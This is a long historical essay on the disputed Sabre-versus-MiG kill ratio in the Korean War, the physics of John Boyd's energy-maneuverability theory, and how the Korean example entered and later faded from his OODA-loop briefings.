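Many writers who favor a low ratio rely on a 2008 briefing by Stillion and Perdue at RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the American military. On one slide, they state that the Sabre pilots shot down "just over 200" MiGs and that the overall ratio was probably closer to 1.8 to 1. They refer to research since the fall of the Soviet Union but do not name any. The briefing is mainly about a possible future war with China, and Korea takes up only a few of its backup slides.

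The main problem is the slide's count of 200 MiGs, which is lower than the 319 aircraft that the Soviets alone reported losing and less than 40 percent of the 543 that the Soviets and Chinese reported together. The slide gives no number of Sabres, but dividing 200 by its ratio of 1.8 gives 111, almost the same as the 110 Sabres that the Air Force attributed to enemy action. Stillion and Perdue seem to have combined a reasonable count of Sabres with a count of MiGs that is far too low, though this is only an inference.

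The source of the 200 figure is harder to identify. The Chinese total of 224 alone would fit the phrase "just over 200", so someone may have mistaken one country's losses for the total across all countries. Or a researcher may have divided the American credits by four, assuming that pilots overclaimed by that factor. Both explanations are guesses, and nobody can check the figure without a source.

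The slide also gives a ratio of 1.3 to 1 against MiGs flown by Soviet pilots. If Sabre pilots destroyed 319 Soviet aircraft at that rate, the Soviets must have shot down 245 Sabres, more than the Air Force lost to all causes. Even 197 Soviet combat losses would imply that the Soviets shot down about 150 Sabres. The ratio is close to the 1.36 to 1 that Stillion later calculated for the first eight months of Sabre operations, so the briefing may have wrongly applied a fair figure for that period to the whole war.

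### How the choice of totals changes the answer

The table below divides six possible totals for MiGs by five possible totals for Sabres.

| MiGs destroyed | 78 Sabres (official air combat) | 100 Sabres (Werrell's estimate) | 110 Sabres (enemy action) | 138 Sabres (one per lost pilot) | 224 Sabres (all causes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (RAND briefing) | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 421 (Soviet losses reduced to 197, plus Chinese) | 5.4 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
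| 543 (Soviet 319, plus Chinese) | 7.0 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 608 (Weapons and Warfare) | 7.8 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| 669 (Soviet 345, Chinese, and 100 North Korean) | 8.6 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 792 (American credits) | 10.2 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 5.7 | 3.5 |

A ratio of about 2 requires either the RAND number of MiGs or the assumption that MiG pilots caused nearly every Sabre loss, including those attributed to accidents. Dividing the enemy's admitted losses, plus an allowance for North Korea, by about 100 Sabres gives a ratio of about 6. Werrell got about 8 by keeping the American credits and raising the Sabre losses to 100. Keeping the official 78 Sabre losses and replacing the American credits with 608 MiGs gives nearly the same ratio.

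Only one cell in the table reaches 10, and it combines the full American credits with the lowest count of American losses. Dividing 669 MiGs, the highest total consistent with the enemy's figures and the defector's guess, by the official count of 78 Sabres lost gives only 8.6. So 10 to 1 is too high for any estimate that uses the enemy's records.

### Are the MiG totals too high?

There is a good argument that 6 to 1 is also too high. During the first eight months, Sabre pilots claimed 2.37 MiGs for each one that the Soviets recorded as lost. If Sabre pilots destroyed all 543 aircraft that the Soviets and Chinese admitted losing, their 792 claims for the whole war come to only 1.46 for each aircraft destroyed. Adding 100 North Korean MiGs lowers that to 1.23. Claims that accurate would be remarkable by the standards of the Second World War.

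The yearly figures follow the same pattern. Werrell's monthly averages imply roughly 370 MiGs credited in 1952 and 290 in the first seven months of 1953. For 1952, the Soviets reported 172 losses and the Chinese had at least 65, so the American overclaiming factor was 1.6 at most. For 1953, the Soviets reported 76 and the Chinese 84, for a factor of about 1.8. Any North Korean losses would lower both factors. On these figures, overclaiming fell in 1952, although it should have grown worse if American officers relaxed their standard of proof that year, as Cleaver argues.

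Overclaiming may really have fallen as Sabre pilots met less experienced opponents. By Werrell's count, American pilots reported 56 MiGs going into spins in 1952 and 1953, and in 35 of those cases they saw the plane crash or its pilot bail out. A parachute is much easier to confirm than a trail of smoke at 35,000 feet, so victories over inexperienced pilots may have produced fewer doubtful claims.

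The Soviet and Chinese totals may instead include many aircraft that no Sabre pilot destroyed. If the early factor of 2.37 held throughout the war, Sabres shot down about 334 MiGs. At least 209 of the 543 admitted losses would then have been due to accidents or other aircraft, and more than that, since some of the 334 MiGs were North Korean. With 100 Sabres lost, the ratio would be 3.3 to 1.

The records now available make it difficult to choose between these explanations, and both may be partly right. A ratio between about 3 and 7 is defensible, with 5 a sensible middle figure. Parity over the whole war is much harder to defend, because the Soviets and Chinese would have to have overstated their own losses several times over or lost most of their aircraft to causes other than Sabres. If Sabre pilots destroyed only 150 MiGs, they overclaimed by a factor of more than five, over twice the early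 rate.

### Which records would narrow the range

The Soviet corps's report is only a summary. A list of individual aircraft with the date and cause of each loss would show whether the 319 losses include a hundred or more noncombat ones, as the conflicting figures for 1953 suggest. If so, removing them would lower the ratio from 5.4 to 4.2, assuming 100 Sabres lost and leaving out North Korea. Some detailed records do exist in Russian archives, since the U.S. Air Force used MiG flight records from there to credit Charles Cleveland with his fifth victory.

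A similar Chinese list would show whether Sabres shot down all 224 MiGs. For North Korea, even a reliable total of losses would help. If the country's own files stay closed, Soviet records of the MiGs delivered to it might set an upper limit on that total. Counting 100 North Korean losses instead of none would raise the ratio from 5.4 to 6.4.

The American files could change the ratio more than any of these. With 543 MiGs lost, the ratio is 7.0 if the Americans lost 78 Sabres in air combat and 4.9 if they lost 110. The difference depends on a few dozen Sabres whose loss the Americans could have classified in more than one way. A historian would need to match each one by date and place with Soviet and Chinese pilots' reports.

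## What did energy-maneuverability theory say about the two fighters?

Boyd worked with a kill ratio of ten to one for the Sabre, though the ratio is well below that in Soviet and Chinese records. He had reason to find his figure strange, because the MiG was the better aircraft on most of what he measured in his own energy-maneuverability (E-M) charts. The mathematics of E-M theory is short enough to derive in full.

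### Height and speed as one quantity

Before E-M theory, people usually compared fighters by top speed, acceleration and wing loading, which is weight divided by wing area. Wing loading gives a rough idea of how tightly an aircraft can turn, but as Hankins (2018) points out, it is far from a full description of how the aircraft maneuvers. For example, a pilot can't tell from wing loading how much speed he will have left at the end of the turn.

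Boyd's answer was to keep track of energy. An aircraft has potential energy because of its height and kinetic energy because of its speed, and a pilot can trade one for the other by diving or climbing. The total is

E = Wh + ½(W/g)V²

where W is the aircraft's weight in pounds, h its height in feet, V its speed through the air in feet per second, and g the acceleration due to gravity, 32.2 feet per second per second. A heavy aircraft has more energy than a light one simply because it is heavy, so to compare them fairly one divides by weight:

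Es = h + V²/2g

Es is the aircraft's specific energy, measured in feet. It is the height the aircraft would reach if the pilot could convert all its speed into height without losing any energy.

A Sabre at 25,000 feet flying at 800 feet per second, or about 545 miles per hour, has a speed term of 800² ÷ 64.4, or about 9,900 feet. Adding that to its altitude gives a specific energy (Es) of about 34,900 feet. A MiG at 30,000 feet has the same specific energy at only 385 miles per hour. The MiG is 5,000 feet higher and the Sabre is 160 miles per hour faster, and in principle either pilot could trade height for speed, or speed for height, to match the other.

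### How fast an aircraft gains energy

Thrust (T) pushes the aircraft forward and drag (D) holds it back. In a climb, part of the weight also pulls it back. Whatever force is left over changes its speed:

T − D − W sin γ = (W/g)(dV/dt)

Here γ is the angle of climb and dV/dt is the rate at which speed changes. Lift doesn't appear because it acts at right angles to the direction of flight. Now multiply both sides by V/W. Since V sin γ is just the rate of climb, dh/dt, the equation becomes

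V(T − D)/W = dh/dt + (V/g)(dV/dt)

The right-hand side is the rate at which Es changes. The left-hand side is the specific excess power:

Ps = V(T − D)/W

Ps is measured in feet per second. A pilot with positive Ps can climb, accelerate, or do some of both. If drag exceeds thrust, Ps is negative and he has to give up height or speed. USAF Test Pilot School's *Performance Flight Test Phase* (1991) derives the same expression for a climb at constant speed, where dV/dt is zero and Ps equals the rate of climb.

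Published climb rates can therefore be used to compare the two fighters. Stillion and Perdue list 7,250 feet per minute for the F-86E and 9,840 for the MiG-15bis, or 121 and 164 feet per second, so the MiG gained energy about 36 percent faster in a steady climb. Pilots could use the same power to gain speed instead. With these values of Ps in level flight at 600 feet per second, the MiG would gain about 60 miles per hour in ten seconds and the Sabre about 44.

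The 36 percent gap comes from each aircraft's best climb, near sea level and at the speed that suited it. At other heights and speeds the gap could be wider, narrower or even reversed, so Boyd needed charts rather than a single number.

### Why turning costs energy

In straight and level flight, the wings produce lift equal to the aircraft's weight. To turn, a pilot banks, and the lift then has to both hold the aircraft up and pull it into the turn. Pilots call the ratio of lift to weight the load factor, n, and express it in g. A level turn at 60 degrees of bank takes 2 g.

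The wings produce the extra lift by meeting the air at a steeper angle, which leaves stronger swirls of air behind them. The resulting drag, called induced drag, grows roughly with the square of the load factor at a given height and speed, so a 4 g turn produces about 16 times the induced drag of level flight.

The table shows the effect for an imaginary fighter about the Sabre's size, flying at 25,000 feet and 800 feet per second. It weighs 14,000 pounds and has 2,500 pounds of thrust at that altitude. In level flight it has 1,500 pounds of drag, of which 170 pounds are induced drag.

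| Load factor | Turn rate (degrees per second) | Drag (lb) | Ps (feet per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (straight flight) | 0 | 1,500 | +57 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2,010 | +28 |
| 2.62 | 5.6 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 4,050 | −89 |

At 2.62 g, drag equals thrust, so the pilot can hold the turn without losing height or speed until he runs low on fuel. This is his sustained turn. At 4 g he turns 60 percent faster, but each second he loses energy equivalent to 89 feet of height. After ten seconds he has turned through 89 degrees instead of 56, and he is either about 900 feet lower or about 25 miles per hour slower. The harder turn may be worth making if it brings his guns onto a MiG, unless a second MiG is waiting above.

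### How to read a chart

A typical E-M chart covers one aircraft at one altitude. Golan (2015) describes a chart with speed along the bottom, turn rate up the side, and contour lines joining points of equal Ps. The table above corresponds to the vertical line at 800 feet per second on such a chart. Along that line, Ps falls from +57 to −89 as turn rate increases, passing through zero at 5.6 degrees per second.

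The Ps = 0 line connects the zero points for all speeds and shows the fastest turn the aircraft can sustain at each one. Below the line, a pilot can climb or accelerate while turning, but above it he loses speed or altitude.

The chart's left edge is the lift limit, where the wing stalls if the pilot turns any harder, and its top edge is the highest load factor the aircraft can stand. The two edges meet at the fastest turn the aircraft can make even for a moment. Rowan Software's *MiG 15 vs. F86 Sabre*, which gives curves calculated for a flight simulator, puts that point for the F-86A at 20 degrees per second and 62 percent of the speed of sound, at 20,000 feet. By the turn-rate formula, this is about 7 g. A real pilot would rarely have reached that point, because a hard turn from high speed slows the aircraft so quickly.

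Some of the diagrams in Boyd's (1965) *Energy-Maneuverability Theory* plotted load factor against speed and showed what an aircraft could do for an instant. Others plotted height against Mach number, which is speed as a fraction of the speed of sound, and showed what it could sustain. Boyd considered the height diagrams the most valuable. To compare two fighters, he laid one set of curves over the other and looked for the regions where each had the advantage.

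Tactical Air Command used energy-maneuverability diagrams to help choose maneuvers for four newer American fighters against the MiG-15 and MiG-17. In the tests, its pilots flew the F-86H, a later and much more powerful Sabre, in place of the MiGs. They had no energy diagrams for the F-86H, so they could make only limited use of the theory in planning the tests.

### Which aircraft turned better?

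In *Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a lecture to Marine officers, Boyd (1989) said the MiG could outclimb and outaccelerate the Sabre "throughout the entire envelope", meaning at every height and speed, and had the better sustained turn. He said its instantaneous turn was better than the Sabre's in some conditions and worse in others. He told the officers that anyone who judged by those measures alone would call the MiG the superior aircraft.

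Stillion and Perdue agree about acceleration but credit the Sabre with "superior turn performance". They don't say whether they mean sustained or instantaneous turns, and the difference matters a great deal here.

Stillion and Perdue's own figures support Boyd on sustained turns. At maximum takeoff weight, the two fighters in their table have nearly the same wing loading, 61.8 pounds per square foot for the Sabre and 60.6 for the MiG. But the MiG has 0.44 pounds of thrust per pound of weight, and the Sabre only 0.29. The MiG also carries about 15 percent less weight per foot of wingspan, which reduces induced drag. Elsewhere in the briefing, Stillion and Perdue warn that a modern fighter with too little thrust for its weight loses more energy in tight turns. By that reasoning, the MiG should have held a turn better than the Sabre in most conditions.

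Instantaneous turns depend instead on how much lift the wing can produce and how much of it the pilot dares to use. An inexperienced MiG pilot had good reason to stay away from the limit on the left of the chart, because the aircraft tended to spin. If Stillion and Perdue meant this kind of turn, they and Boyd hardly disagree.

The advantage also depended on height and speed, and at two extremes the RAND table is enough to show which fighter had it. The Test Pilot School defines an aircraft's service ceiling as the height at which it can climb at only 100 feet per minute. If the ceilings in the table are service ceilings, a Sabre pilot at his ceiling of 47,200 feet had almost no Ps left, and nearly any turn would have cost him height or speed. A MiG pilot beside him, more than 3,600 feet below his own ceiling, could turn gently without losing either.

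Near the ground at full speed, the Sabre had the advantage. At its top speed of 668 miles per hour, the MiG had zero Ps even in straight flight. The Sabre could reach 679, so at 668 it still had a little excess thrust for turning. Boyd's phrase "entire envelope" therefore slightly overstates the MiG's advantage. The margin is only 11 miles per hour, but that part of the envelope mattered to a Sabre pilot chasing a MiG at low level.

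An aircraft's version and fuel load could also change the comparison. From 1952, mechanics refitted some F-model Sabres with a wing that extended farther forward and allowed harder turns at high speed. *Korean War Jet Fighters*, a page on an enthusiast's website, gives wing loadings of 47.9 pounds per square foot for the F-86F and 50.8 for the MiG, the reverse of the RAND table's order. It concludes that the two began a turn about even but that the MiG had much more thrust in reserve. In combat, Sabres also had to carry fuel for the long flight home, and the extra weight hurt their climb and turn.

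According to the same page, the American test pilots who flew the MiG that No Kum-Sok brought south all preferred the Sabre, though they may not have been able to say anything else at the time. Their preference doesn't contradict Boyd's charts, because a pilot may like an aircraft for its view, its gunsight or its handling near a stall, none of which Ps measures.

Boyd was probably right about sustained turns at most heights, but the Sabre probably did better in many short, hard turns. Which aircraft turned better depended on the conditions.

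### Did Korea inspire the theory?

Boyd came to E-M theory mainly through the classroom, though popular accounts often tie it to the Korean air war. Code7700, an aviation website, introduces the theory with the question of how the Sabre kept beating a MiG that was better on paper. This suggests that Boyd saw the weaker aircraft win as a young pilot and spent ten years working out why.

*Aerial Attack Study* (Boyd, 1964), the revised edition of Boyd's tactics manual from Nellis, starts with a fighter attacking a bomber, because an exact analysis is easier when only the fighter maneuvers. It also covers the high-speed yo-yo, in which an attacker closing too fast to follow his target's turn pulls up, slows as he climbs, and drops back down behind the target. He trades speed for height in the climb and regains speed in the descent. Boyd was already teaching pilots to manage energy, but without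 a formula for it.

Boyd found the formula while studying engineering at Georgia Tech in the early 1960s. Thermodynamics is largely about energy changing from one form to another, with some lost as waste heat each time. According to Robert Coram's biography, Boyd was describing air combat to a fellow student when he saw that he could treat a dogfight the same way, with height and speed as the two forms of energy and drag as the loss. Coram drew on a long interview that Boyd gave the Air Force in 1977, which is available in *The Autobiography of John Boyd* (Slightly East of New, 2024). The story therefore depends a good deal on Boyd's memory some fifteen years after the event.

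The Air Force then sent Boyd to Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where he met Thomas Christie, who had the mathematics Boyd's idea required and access to a powerful computer. They needed the computer because a full comparison means finding thrust and drag at every combination of height, speed and load factor. With 50 heights, 20 speeds and 7 load factors, that is 7,000 calculations for each aircraft. AVweb's review of Coram's book, *Review of “Boyd”*, says that others at first scoffed at the idea of reducing fighter tactics to equations and charts.

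Edward Rutowski, an engineer at the Douglas aircraft company, had already published nearly the same equations in 1954. He used them to study aircraft performance and had no interest in dogfighting. Hankins thinks that Boyd developed the idea independently but, citing the 1977 interview, writes that Boyd admitted copying Rutowski's charts after denying it for years. One of Boyd's associates replied that Boyd had always given Rutowski credit. Hankins and the associate also differ over what Rutowski was calculating. Hankins mentions fuel and range, while the associate remembers the fastest way to climb, which the Test Pilot School still names after Rutowski. Boyd's main addition was to compare two fighters by overlaying their curves.

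Rutowski's paper is good evidence that nobody needed the Korean kill ratio to find these equations, and Boyd's path to the theory can be explained without it. The Korean War made Boyd a fighter pilot and probably gave him his interest in the problem. Once he had the method, the Sabre and the MiG were natural aircraft to compare.

### Why the charts made the ratio look wrong

The equations do not depend on the kill ratio. They follow from Newton's laws and use only height, speed, thrust, drag and weight. If a historian proved that the Sabres had lost more fights than they won, the MiG's Ps at 25,000 feet would not change. An engineer could show that a particular chart was wrong by measuring the aircraft's drag again, but not by counting combat losses.

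The puzzle depends on assuming that the fighter with more available energy should win more often. That assumption is reasonable, and much of the charts' appeal to pilots and designers rested on it. If it held in Korea, the MiGs should have done at least as well as the Sabres. A loss of ten MiGs for every Sabre would mean that the aircraft with the worse charts had won overwhelmingly.

The size of the puzzle depends on which kill ratio one accepts. The ratio of 1.36 to 1 in the first months needs little explanation, since the MiG climbed and accelerated better, while the Sabre was better in some turns and in a dive. A ratio of about 5 to 1 for the whole war is harder to reconcile with the charts, but it combines results against opponents of very different skill. The theory has no formula for converting a 36 percent advantage in climb into an expected number of kills, so it provides no baseline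 for judging how unusual either ratio is.

The theory also leaves out a good deal about the aircraft. The Test Pilot School explains that the standard performance model treats an airplane as a single point with forces acting on it. A point cannot roll or pitch, so the equations can show how well a fighter holds a turn but not how quickly its pilot can switch from one turn to another. Boyd eventually decided that the Sabre's advantage over the MiG was in making that switch faster.

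## How did Korea enter Boyd's theory of the decision cycle?

Boyd came to this view of the Sabre after trying to explain test results from two much newer aircraft. In 1974 the Air Force began testing two prototype lightweight fighters, the General Dynamics YF-16 and the Northrop YF-17, and some of the results surprised the analysts who had tried to predict them. Boyd turned his explanation into a general rule about conflict in a 1976 briefing, and by 1978 the Sabre and the MiG were his leading example of it. Many later writers reversed this order and said he discovered the theory by trying to explain the Korean kill ratio.

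### The test flights of 1974

The YF-16's first flight, on January 20, 1974, was unplanned, according to Slightly East of New's *John, Pierre, and Harry*. The test pilot had meant only to taxi at high speed, but the aircraft began rocking from side to side and he judged it safer to take off. The YF-17 first flew that June, and the Air Force chose the YF-16 in January 1975.

Because the Air Force wanted to fly both aircraft before buying either, Boyd could compare computer predictions with real flights. Several groups had programs that simulated air combat, and each thought its own was the best. In his 1989 lecture to Marine officers, Boyd said he had agreed to run them all, provided each group named the better aircraft before anyone ran the flight data. The predictions were right in some areas and wrong in others, and the groups could not work out why. Boyd didn't tell the Marines which predictions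 had failed or by how much, so it is hard to judge how well his explanation fitted.

Boyd thought the programs did not account for the test pilots getting rid of energy on purpose. He said people at the time thought a pilot should always gain energy or at least conserve it. But a pilot with an attacker close behind him may do better to turn so hard that he slows abruptly. The attacker, still moving fast, slides past and ends up in front of the defender's guns. On the energy-maneuverability charts, the defender wants a strongly negative Ps for a few seconds.

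The pilot then wants to gain energy quickly, because other aircraft are usually nearby. Boyd told the Marines that a pilot who spends too long on one opponent gets tunnel vision, and somebody else shoots him down. So a pilot needs to get into a fight, fire and get out, adding and shedding energy as he goes. Boyd called this style of flying "hoppy, skippy, jerky."

### From dogfights to war in general

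Boyd (1976), in *New Conception for Air-to-Air Combat*, gave this ability a more formal name, "fast transients." He dated the briefing August 4, 1976, about a year after he retired, and wrote it because of a small NASA contract. Slightly East of New's *Fast transients?* (2010) quotes his definition from slide 18, the ability to "both lose energy and gain energy more quickly while outturning an adversary." Engineers could test an aircraft against that definition by recording its speed, height and rate of turn.

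On the next slide, Boyd moved from aircraft to a general principle, writing that to win, one should operate at a faster tempo than one's adversaries, or "inside our adversaries' time scales." Doing so would make one's side look ambiguous to the enemy, causing confusion and disorder. He concluded that whoever can handle the quickest rate of change survives, and he applied this to waging war as well as to air combat.

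Chet Richards, a close associate of Boyd's who writes the Slightly East of New website, admires this leap but asks what "quickest rate of change" means for anything other than a fighter. Boyd had defined a quick change precisely for a fighter, but an army has no specific excess power. One could time how quickly each headquarters issues new orders, but quick orders can still send troops to the wrong place.

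The slide also included a psychological claim that the test flights could not support. The flights could show that one aircraft changed maneuvers faster than another, but the pilots were not trying to kill each other, and none broke down mentally under the strain. Boyd probably drew that part of the theory from elsewhere. In the same year he wrote "Destruction and Creation", an essay on how people take apart and rebuild their ideas of the world. Both the essay and the briefing deal with mismatches between what people expect and what is happening.

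The four-stage loop came later. In his 1976 slides, Boyd wrote of the adversary's "time scales", and by 1978 he was describing a loop of observation, decision and action. In the version he showed the Marines in 1989, he had replaced "time scales" on the same slide with "observation-orientation-decision-action time cycle or loop."

### Eleven to one

The Air Force interviewed Boyd on January 28, 1977, as part of a project called Corona Ace, which Ivari's *John Boyd* describes as a study of air combat proficiency and the traits of future aces. Slightly East of New infers from the conversation that the interviewer, Lieutenant Colonel John Dick, was also a fighter pilot.

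Boyd told Dick that the Sabre's exchange rate against the MiG was "somewhere between 10 and 14 to one", which he rounded to 11. Ten to one was the Air Force's settled figure, and 14 to one was its most flattering. Boyd could not check these figures against Soviet or Chinese loss records, which were still closed.

Boyd's view that better training could not account for so wide a margin comes from the same interview. It was a judgment, and Robinson reports no calculation behind it. To work out how much of the kill ratio was due to the aircraft, Boyd would have needed to know how large a ratio a given difference in training produces between equal aircraft, and who was flying the MiGs from month to month.

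Boyd presented the Korean case to a military audience in May 1978, at a seminar on attacking tanks from the air at a Hilton hotel in Springfield, Virginia. In the program printed with the proceedings (Battelle, 1979), his talk, "Patterns of Conflict," is scheduled for two hours on the afternoon of May 25. Robinson's notes date the talk to May 26, but Pierre Sprey, one of Boyd's allies in the Fighter Mafia, spoke on the 26th and referred to "the talk yesterday", so the program is probably right.

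Boyd's audience wanted to know how to stop a Soviet armored attack in Europe, and his most prominent example of the loop was jet combat over the Yalu. He again gave the kill ratio as 11 to 1, or between 10 and 14 to 1. He linked the Sabre's canopy to observation and its hydraulic controls to decision and action.

Sprey's talk shows that fast transients were still a practical idea for aircraft designers. He wanted a small, cheap antitank aircraft that could make what he called a button hook turn, slowing sharply while turning so that its pilot could attack a tank soon after spotting it. He credited the idea largely to Boyd's work on fast transients in fighters. The proposal had nothing to do with Korea.

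### The argument, step by step

The table puts together the Korean argument from the 1977 interview, the 1978 briefing and the 1989 lecture.

| Step | Boyd's claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The MiG was as good as the Sabre, or better, in climb, acceleration and sustained turns. | Measured or calculated from aircraft data |
| 2 | Sabre pilots still destroyed about 11 MiGs for every Sabre lost. | Counted, but from American credits |
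| 3 | Better American training cannot explain so wide a margin. | Boyd's judgment |
| 4 | The Sabre's bubble canopy let its pilot see more. | Measurable on the ground; its effect in combat is an inference |
| 5 | The Sabre's hydraulic controls let its pilot switch maneuvers sooner. | Measurable in flight |
| 6 | The Sabre pilot therefore completed his decision cycle faster. | Inference |
| 7 | The MiG pilot fell behind, became confused and lost. | Inference |

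Boyd's account of the aircraft was well founded. In 1989 he compared the Sabre's controls to power steering in a car and described how a pilot could use them against a MiG behind him. The Sabre pilot turned one way, quickly reversed the turn, and kept reversing. The MiG responded more slowly than the Sabre each time, so it drifted forward until it was in front. Boyd added that the MiG could win if the Sabre pilot stayed in one turn.

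The inference from better equipment to a faster decision cycle is much weaker. No instrument aboard a Sabre could measure how long its pilot took to notice a MiG or decide what to do about it. A wide view might also save a pilot by showing him an attacker he would otherwise never have seen. That is an advantage in information, which he could have even if he decided slowly.

The controls can speed up only the last stage of the cycle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each pilot needs three seconds to observe, orient and decide. The MiG then takes one second to change maneuver and the Sabre takes half a second, so the MiG pilot's cycle lasts 4 seconds and the Sabre pilot's lasts 3.5. The Sabre pilot completes eight cycles in the time the MiG pilot completes seven, so he gains one move every 28 seconds. That could decide a long turning fight, but it is a much smaller advantage than in van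 Creveld's comparison with chess, where one player makes two moves for each of his opponent's. Boyd's argument for a larger advantage requires the canopy or the pilot's training to save a good deal of time as well.

The delay also builds up only while the MiG pilot keeps answering each turn. He could avoid it by climbing away, which his aircraft did better than the Sabre. Boyd's argument is therefore stronger for pilots who stayed in a close fight than for those who made one pass and left.

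In the lecture, Boyd's evidence of confusion came from the Second World War rather than Korea. He recalled a book by a pilot whose name the transcriber could not make out, probably the American ace Don Gentile. The book described a German pilot who fought well at first, then seemed to break down mentally under the pressure of the author's maneuvers. On another day, the same thing nearly happened to the author before someone rescued him. The story makes it believable that a pilot's mind can fail in this way, but it doesn't show how many MiG pilots lost for that reason.

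### What changed between 1977 and 1989

In the 1977 interview, Boyd treated the Americans' better training as a rival explanation, one too small to account for the ratio. In the 1989 lecture, he made training part of the loop. He told the Marines that a pilot's orientation depends on his previous experience and training as well as on what he can see, "so our training was also better."

This is a sensible account of how people make decisions, since a trained pilot does recognize a situation sooner, but it makes the Korean example much harder to test. Evidence that training explained most of the Sabres' success would have counted against Boyd's 1977 version, but in the 1989 version he could have accepted it as proof that the Americans had better orientation. If the canopy, the controls and the training can all count as support for the theory, testing it requires some other result that would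 count against it, and Boyd didn't offer one for Korea.

The ratio also disappeared from Boyd's talks. Robinson cites a recording of "Patterns of Conflict" in which Boyd promises to dispel the "myth" that the MiG was the more maneuverable aircraft, using the loop as a new way to compare the two. Boyd gives no ratio there or in the 1989 lecture. Robinson follows an estimate that dates the recording to the early to middle 1980s, based on a sign that mentions Representative Jim Lightfoot. Lightfoot entered Congress in January 1985, so the recording is probably from that year or later.

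Robinson suggests that Boyd may have learned that the figure was wrong. He had at least been warned, because critics were questioning the Korean data by then. In a 1985 book, the Air Force officer Walter Kross reported that planners put the ratio at only 4.9 to 1 through December 1952 and at 20 to 1 afterward. Kross said the Russians had gone by then, but Soviet pilots stayed into the spring of 1953. No one has produced a statement from Boyd explaining why he stopped using the number, and he may instead have felt he no longer needed it.

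In 1978 Boyd offered the lopsided result in Korea as evidence and used the loop to explain it. By 1989 he had left the result out and was using the loop to show that the Sabre was "a better airplane", with its success in the background. Listeners who already accepted the loop could find the example illuminating, but without a result to explain, it gave doubters little reason to accept the loop.

Boyd also distinguished tempo from speed in 1989. When one of the officers asked whether a side had to act first, Boyd said no. A side could be slow as long as it slowed its enemy down even more, he said, and he gave the guerrillas in Vietnam as an example. In his foreword to the collection by Brown and Osinga, the political scientist Grant Hammond complains that people have widely misread the loop as a recipe for winning by speeding up. Boyd's 1976 call for a faster tempo contributed to this misreading.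 The Korean example probably did too, since its most memorable part is an aircraft with quicker controls.

### Was Korea the foundation?

In the early 1980s Roger Spiller, a historian at the US Army's staff college, wrote an unpublished critique of Boyd and sent him a copy. Spiller said that Boyd had based the OODA loop on air combat between the MiG and the Sabre. He added that nobody had openly challenged the basic data, but that there was apparently classified information that might cast doubt on Boyd's conclusions. According to Spiller, Boyd knew of this information and did not think it damaged his view.

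Boyd wrote on the critique itself that the loop had come from "work and anomalies associated with evolution and flight tests of YF-16/17." He noted that the information he had been referring to was the University of Chicago's work on the Korean War.

Robinson thinks the Chicago work could be either of two reports. One is John Wester's 1954 report on how well the Sabre's gunsight worked. The other is a 1955 study of fighter pilots' performance by Dennis Strawbridge and Nannette Kahn, who found that many Sabre pilots received credit for MiGs they had never fired at, because the MiG pilots lost control and crashed or bailed out. Robinson thinks Spiller may have meant the kill ratio by "basic data". But Strawbridge and Kahn repeated the 10-to-1 figure, so if theirs was the Chicago work, the problem was with how the MiGs were lost rather than how many.

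Their finding could support either side. Robinson attributes such crashes to a fault in the MiG, which could flip into a spin at very high speed, and says they had nothing to do with decision cycles. Boyd could have replied that a pilot who loses control while trying to follow a Sabre is the overwhelmed opponent his theory predicts. Deciding between them would require knowing what each MiG pilot was doing when his aircraft went out of control.

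The documents favor Boyd's account of where the idea came from. In 1976, several years before Spiller challenged him, he defined fast transients in terms of gaining and losing energy, which fits the puzzle of the prototypes. In 1989 he again told the Marines that the ideas had come from studies of the YF-16 and YF-17. He said he had seen what the comparison of the Sabre and the MiG was missing only after he worked on the prototypes. He had a reason to give Spiller this answer, because it based the theory on something other than the disputed data. But the 1976 slides support his account without relying on his later memory.

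Boyd's experience in Korea may still have prepared him to notice the pattern. Ian Brown, who transcribed the lectures, thinks the contrast between Soviet and American fighters stayed with Boyd after the war and that he returned to it when developing his theory. Robert Coram's biography describes him listing the attributes of the two aircraft and going into trances for days as he searched for the answer. Both accounts are compatible with the prototypes having supplied the missing idea.

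Spiller has the better case on the evidence Boyd offered for the loop. The prototypes could show that some aircraft change maneuvers faster, but not that faster changes lead to confusion and defeat in battle. To show that, Boyd needed real fights, and in 1978 he relied most on Korea. In 1989 he gave three examples right after introducing the loop: the German defeat of France in 1940, the Sabre against the MiG in Korea, and the Israeli hostage rescue at Entebbe in 1976. Only the Korean example came from air combat, where the idea had started. Boyd's reply therefore corrected Spiller about the history of the theory but did not answer his doubts about the evidence.

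### How others kept the example alive

The journalist James Fallows brought the argument to a wide audience in *The Atlantic* in October 1979. He gave no ratio but wrote that Sabres had "consistently gunned down" MiGs that were supposedly the better planes, and he credited Boyd's cycles. He repeated the point two years later in his book *National Defense*. William Lind, a civilian who helped bring Boyd's ideas to the Marine Corps, gave the ratio as 10 to 1 in his 1985 *Maneuver Warfare Handbook* and again the next year in a book with Senator Gary Hart. In both books the Korean air war comes just before the loop and is the most prominent example. Boyd's supporters were therefore spreading the ratio at about the time Boyd was leaving it out.

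Writers also began to treat the example as the origin of the theory. Robert Leonhard, in a book on maneuver warfare, wrote that Boyd had been investigating why American pilots kept winning dogfights in Korea. In *Modern Strategy* (1999), the strategist Colin Gray described Boyd as a fighter pilot who looked into the reasons for a 10-to-1 ratio and found in the loop "the essential logic of success in battle." Gray thought the result deserved to be called grand theory. He gives the same history as Spiller, but approvingly, and leaves out the YF-16 and YF-17.

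Hammond also gave 10 to 1 in his 2001 study of Boyd, although he included Kross's figures and said that the ratio had fluctuated "wildly." The fluctuation should have led him to ask why a fixed difference in canopies and controls produced such different results from one period to the next. Coram doubted the ratio in his biography a year later but had no other figure to replace it. Frans Osinga, a Dutch air force officer whose book on Boyd's thought is among the most thorough, accepted 10 to 1, and so did Richards in a book that applied Boyd's ideas to business.

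These books took the ratio from the Air Force's count or from one another, so they do not independently confirm it. None of the passages that Robinson quotes contains a new comparison with enemy losses. Robinson made the same mistake in *The Blind Strategist* (2021), a book highly critical of Boyd, where he accepted the 10-to-1 figure and wrote that the loop explained it. He changed his mind after Hankins told him that the ratio was almost certainly wrong.

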